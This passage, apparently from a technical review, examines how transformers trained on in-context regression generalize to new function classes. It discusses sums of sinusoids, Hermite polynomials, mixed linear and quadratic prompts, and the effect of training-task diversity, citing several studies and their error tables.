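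A similar caution applies to the small ReLU networks that Goddard and colleagues used to extend their spherical-cap experiments, because some test functions with parameters far outside the cap were equivalent to training functions. These networks had three inputs, three hidden units and 12 parameters. When all the parameters came from one sphere, models began to generalize at a cap angle of about 60 degrees. But the pole of this cap was a single first-layer weight, and swapping two hidden units changes the parameters without changing the function. A swap can therefore move a network from near the pole to about 90 degrees away.

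### When no trained class fits

In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained three transformers, each on a different class of functions with 20 inputs: linear functions, weighted sums of squared inputs, and ReLU networks. They tested each model on all three classes. With enough examples from an unfamiliar class, a model's error approached the error of a function from its own training class fitted to the same examples by gradient descent.

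The error of the linear and quadratic models also peaked at 20 examples when they were tested on a new class. Least squares has the same peak when labels are noisy. The part of the new function that the trained class can't represent seems to act as noise.

Fitting a function from the trained class can be less accurate than always predicting zero. For example, a weighted sum of squared inputs is uncorrelated with each input, so the best linear prediction without a constant term is zero. Least squares would instead fit chance correlations in the examples, and with 40 examples its error would be roughly twice that of always predicting zero.

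Wang and colleagues trained a fourth model on a mixture of the three classes and tested it on square-root functions, cubic functions, sums of a linear and a quadratic function, and networks with sigmoid units. Its error was similar to that of the ReLU model, which was the best specialist in all four cases. The mixed model had trained on linear and quadratic functions separately, but on their sums it did only about as well as the ReLU specialist. Least squares on the 20 inputs and their squares would predict such a sum exactly given at least 40 examples.

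The researchers call this a "low-test-error preference". They prove a version of it for a Bayes predictor whose training tasks are linear functions grouped in clusters. Under some conditions, the predictor shifts weight towards the cluster whose central function fits the examples better, even if the examples come from an unfamiliar kind of function. A second effect favors clusters whose training inputs resemble those in the prompt. The numerical checks of the theorem used the Bayes formula, not a trained transformer. The evidence from trained transformers comes from the four-function experiment and a test of a pretrained language model. In that test, the model had to classify sentences by sentiment, type or location, with meaningless strings as labels. As the prompt got longer, the model settled on the criterion behind the examples. Because one of the three criteria always fit, this test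 did not involve an unfamiliar kind of rule.

In another experiment, the model had to compute w·x, round it to a category and output an arbitrary label for that category. The query's label usually appeared among the examples in the prompt, so the model could copy it once it had found the category. After training on a wide enough range of labels, a model could use labels absent from its training. The wider range did not help when an unfamiliar quadratic rule determined the categories, even though the right label was usually in the prompt.

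### Adding a line to a sinusoid

Yadlowsky and colleagues tested whether a model can add functions from two classes it has learned separately. Each input was a single number drawn from a standard normal distribution. They trained one transformer on lines f(x) = βx, another on sinusoids f(x) = β cos(2πωx), and a third on an equal mixture of the two. They then held the set of examples fixed and varied the query to plot the whole predicted curve.

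The mixed model fitted both lines and sinusoids well. None of the models predicted well on a weighted sum of a line and a sinusoid, although the one trained only on lines came close to the line of best fit. The mixed model's predictions were reasonable when the weights made one part dominate, but they were erratic and not justified by the examples when both parts contributed substantially.

A transformer can learn such sums if they appear in training. Panwar and colleagues trained transformers on sums of up to ten sine and ten cosine frequencies, and the models matched the Bayes predictor or strong conventional methods. The examples also contain enough information to determine the sum, since only its slope, amplitude and frequency are unknown.

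However, the training loss does not favor finding that form, because training could not produce such a prompt. The training labels had no noise, and neither a line nor a sinusoid fits these examples. A Bayes predictor that allowed for a little noise would average a fitted line and a fitted sinusoid, weighted by their probabilities. This averaging can work for linear functions of intermediate sparsity, but it fails here because neither fit is close.

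The second test used frequencies that were rare in training. The researchers had drawn ω from a gamma distribution with mean 1, Gamma(6, 1/6). They estimated that the chance of a frequency below 0.01 or above 5 was less than one in ten million, or about 100 of the billion training prompts. For a model trained only on sinusoids, the exact expected number is about 23, nearly all with frequencies above 5. The models handled moderately rare frequencies, but their predictions were much worse at extremely rare ones.

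These functions still belong to the trained class, so a nonzero probability in training is not enough for the model to predict a function well. Rarity may not be the only cause of the failure, though. At a frequency of 5, the function completes 20 cycles between −2 and 2, so a small error in the estimated frequency ruins the prediction. Training a model with such frequencies in every batch would show how much of the failure comes from this sensitivity.

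Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that in-context learning may depend more on how well the training data cover the space of functions than on a general ability to extrapolate. Both tests support this for the models they trained. However, the evidence is a set of predicted curves for individual prompts, so it shows that the failures occur but not how often.

With one input, joining neighbouring points with straight lines would predict sums reasonably well where the examples lie close together. The mixed model did nothing similar, which makes its failure on sums more telling than it would be in 20 dimensions, where the examples are always far apart and no such simple method is available. The size of its errors therefore can't be carried over to models with many inputs.

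### Sums of fixed functions

Later experiments with sums had a different result. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* trained 6-layer GPT-2 models on functions of one number, with 150 examples per prompt. A model trained only on multiples of one cosine failed on other cosines, much as linear models fail on tasks outside their training subspace.

The researchers then trained a model on multiples of three cosines. Each training prompt used only one of the three, but the model also had low errors on combinations of them. The same happened with three Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated when the input is normally distributed. The first three are x, (x² − 1)/√2 and (x³ − 3x)/√6.

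A simple procedure would explain this success. Call the three polynomials h₁, h₂ and h₃, and suppose the function is 2h₁ − h₃. Over many examples, the averages of y·h₁(x), y·h₂(x) and y·h₃(x) approach the correct coefficients, 2, 0 and −1. A model that computes all three averages for every prompt can therefore predict sums without training on them. The Bayes predictor for the training prompts would first identify which of the three functions produced the examples and so couldn't predict sums. These models seem to do better on sums because they don't match it.

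The same procedure would not work for the line and the sinusoid. The three cosines stay the same throughout training, so only their coefficients are unknown. Yadlowsky and colleagues, however, varied the sinusoid's frequency between prompts, so their model had to find the frequency before it could estimate an amplitude. Adding a line makes the frequency harder to find.

But keeping the functions fixed does not guarantee success. In *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one model on multiples of sin x, cos x, sin 2x, cos 2x and sin 3x, but not on their sums. They trained a second model on the same amount of data, with sums of sin x and sin 2x in place of sin 3x. The table gives squared errors with 31 to 40 examples. The last column is the error from guessing a random value within the function's range.

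| Test function, with random coefficients | No sums in training | One kind of sum in training | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin x + cos x | 0.0017 | 0.0027 | 0.093 |
| sin 2x + cos 2x | 0.0048 | 0.0005 | 0.097 |
| cos x + cos 2x | 0.0078 | 0.0009 | 0.091 |
| cos x + sin 2x | 0.047 | 0.0053 | 0.10 |
| sin x + cos 2x | 0.061 | 0.0002 | 0.095 |
| All four | 0.18 | 0.0007 | 0.36 |

Both models had errors below 0.0001 on the single functions. The first model was much worse on every sum, but its errors varied widely. It did best on the two sums whose parts have the same frequency. These sums are sinusoids shifted sideways, so they resemble the training functions more than the others do.

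Training on one kind of sum greatly reduced the errors on nearly all the others. The second model apparently learned to add functions in general, not only the pair it had seen. This also took much less training than covering every combination would have.

It is unclear why the first model failed on sums when the model trained on three cosines succeeded. The successful model was smaller and had longer prompts, but nobody has varied these settings one at a time. Prompt length alone may not explain the difference, because the first model's average error on sums fell only from 0.067 with 11 to 20 examples to 0.049 with 31 to 40.

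Zhang and colleagues also report that training on more products of sinusoids improves predictions on other products, but this result is harder to interpret. By their definition, the product of sin x and cos x is a multiple of sin 2x, which their model trained without products had learned almost perfectly. But that model's reported error on this product was 0.027, more than half that of random guessing, so the functions they tested may have differed from the definition. The average error of the model trained on four products also includes those four products, which exaggerates the improvement on new ones.

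Pretraining on text did not remove the need for training examples that combine functions. The language model LLaMA-3, fine-tuned on simple functions, could not learn compositions of them in context. After fine-tuning on a few kinds of composition, it could learn others.

### Training on many related classes

Training on a wider range of function classes can also teach a model to handle new ones. Panwar and colleagues built classes from the 55 possible products of two inputs, including squares, in a 10-input problem. Each class used 10 of these products, and its functions were weighted sums of those 10. They trained transformers on K classes, with K from 10 to 5,000, and tested them on new classes.

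For small K, the models did poorly on the new sets. As K grew, they approached the accuracy of Lasso applied to all 55 products, a method suited to functions that use only a few of them. Meanwhile, their accuracy on the training sets fell until it matched their accuracy on new ones. With large K, the models must have stopped relying on the particular list of sets. Even 5,000 sets are a tiny share of the about 29 billion possible.

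The failure at K = 10 is partly due to test functions that used products missing from the training data. Ten random sets leave out about 7 of the 55 products on average, so there were many such functions. With 100 sets, the training data almost certainly contain all 55 products, and a new set only combines them in a new way.

When Wang and colleagues increased the variety of training tasks without adding new classes, their models did not get better at unfamiliar classes.

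### Linear and quadratic examples in one prompt

*When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026) trained 12-layer transformers on linear functions of two inputs and on weighted sums of the two squared inputs. Each training prompt contained only one kind of function, but the test prompts switched between them. Some began with up to 20 examples of a linear function, continued with up to 20 of an unrelated quadratic function and ended with a query for the quadratic one. Others used the reverse order.

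More examples from the first function raised the error, and more from the second lowered it, with diminishing returns. The researchers call this "context stickiness". Training order also mattered. Models trained first on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest after a switch to quadratic examples. Models trained on one of the two classes, chosen at random at each step, recovered least.

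Ordinary regression would produce much the same pattern. If it fits a quadratic function to all the examples, including the linear ones, the linear labels pull the estimated weights towards zero because they are uncorrelated with the squared inputs. With equal numbers of both kinds, the weights come out at about half their true size, and the error is about a quarter of the error from predicting zero. With four times as many quadratic examples as linear ones, it is about 4%.

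Rød and colleagues did not compare their models with such a method, so the results do not show that the transformers are influenced by earlier examples more than a regression would be. The pull towards zero could also explain why a few linear examples sometimes reduced the error when there were very few quadratic examples. The researchers similarly suggest that the linear examples favor smaller quadratic coefficients.

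The models trained on quadratic functions last recovered quickly, but they did much worse when the switch went from quadratic to linear examples. The researchers interpret this as forgetting the earlier class. A model that has mostly forgotten linear functions is less likely to mistake a quadratic prompt for a linear one, so its fast recovery does not show that it is better at detecting a switch.

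In all these tests, the prompt contains no explicit sign that the function has changed, and the function never changed within a training prompt. Training on prompts where it does change would show whether a transformer can learn to discard the examples from before the change.

### Three meanings of a new class

Researchers use "new class" for at least three different relationships between the test functions and the training functions.

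| Relationship | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The trained class contains the new functions | Linear functions after ReLU networks | Success, but more slowly than with a method made for linear functions |
| The new functions combine trained ones | A line plus a sinusoid | Erratic predictions when both parts matter |
| | Sums of three fixed cosines | Low errors without any sums in training |
| | Sums of sinusoids after training on one kind of sum | Low errors on most other sums |
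| The new functions are neither | Quadratic functions after linear ones | Roughly the predictions of a linear fit, with an error peak at 20 examples |

A method that works for every function in the trained class also works for new functions that belong to that class. It may still do worse than a method specialized for the new functions, because it can't exploit what is special about them.

Combinations are a stricter test, and their difficulty depends on what the model must infer from the prompt. If the component functions are fixed, summing them only adds coefficients to estimate, so the problem remains linear regression. If each component has its own unknown frequency or shape, the model must separate the components before it can identify either one.

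When a function is neither in the trained classes nor a combination of them, how well a model does depends on how closely a trained function can approximate the new one. ReLU networks can approximate many shapes, which probably explains why the model trained on them did best on all four of Wang and colleagues' unfamiliar functions. A model trained only on linear functions has no similarly close approximation to a sum of squares, however many examples the prompt contains.
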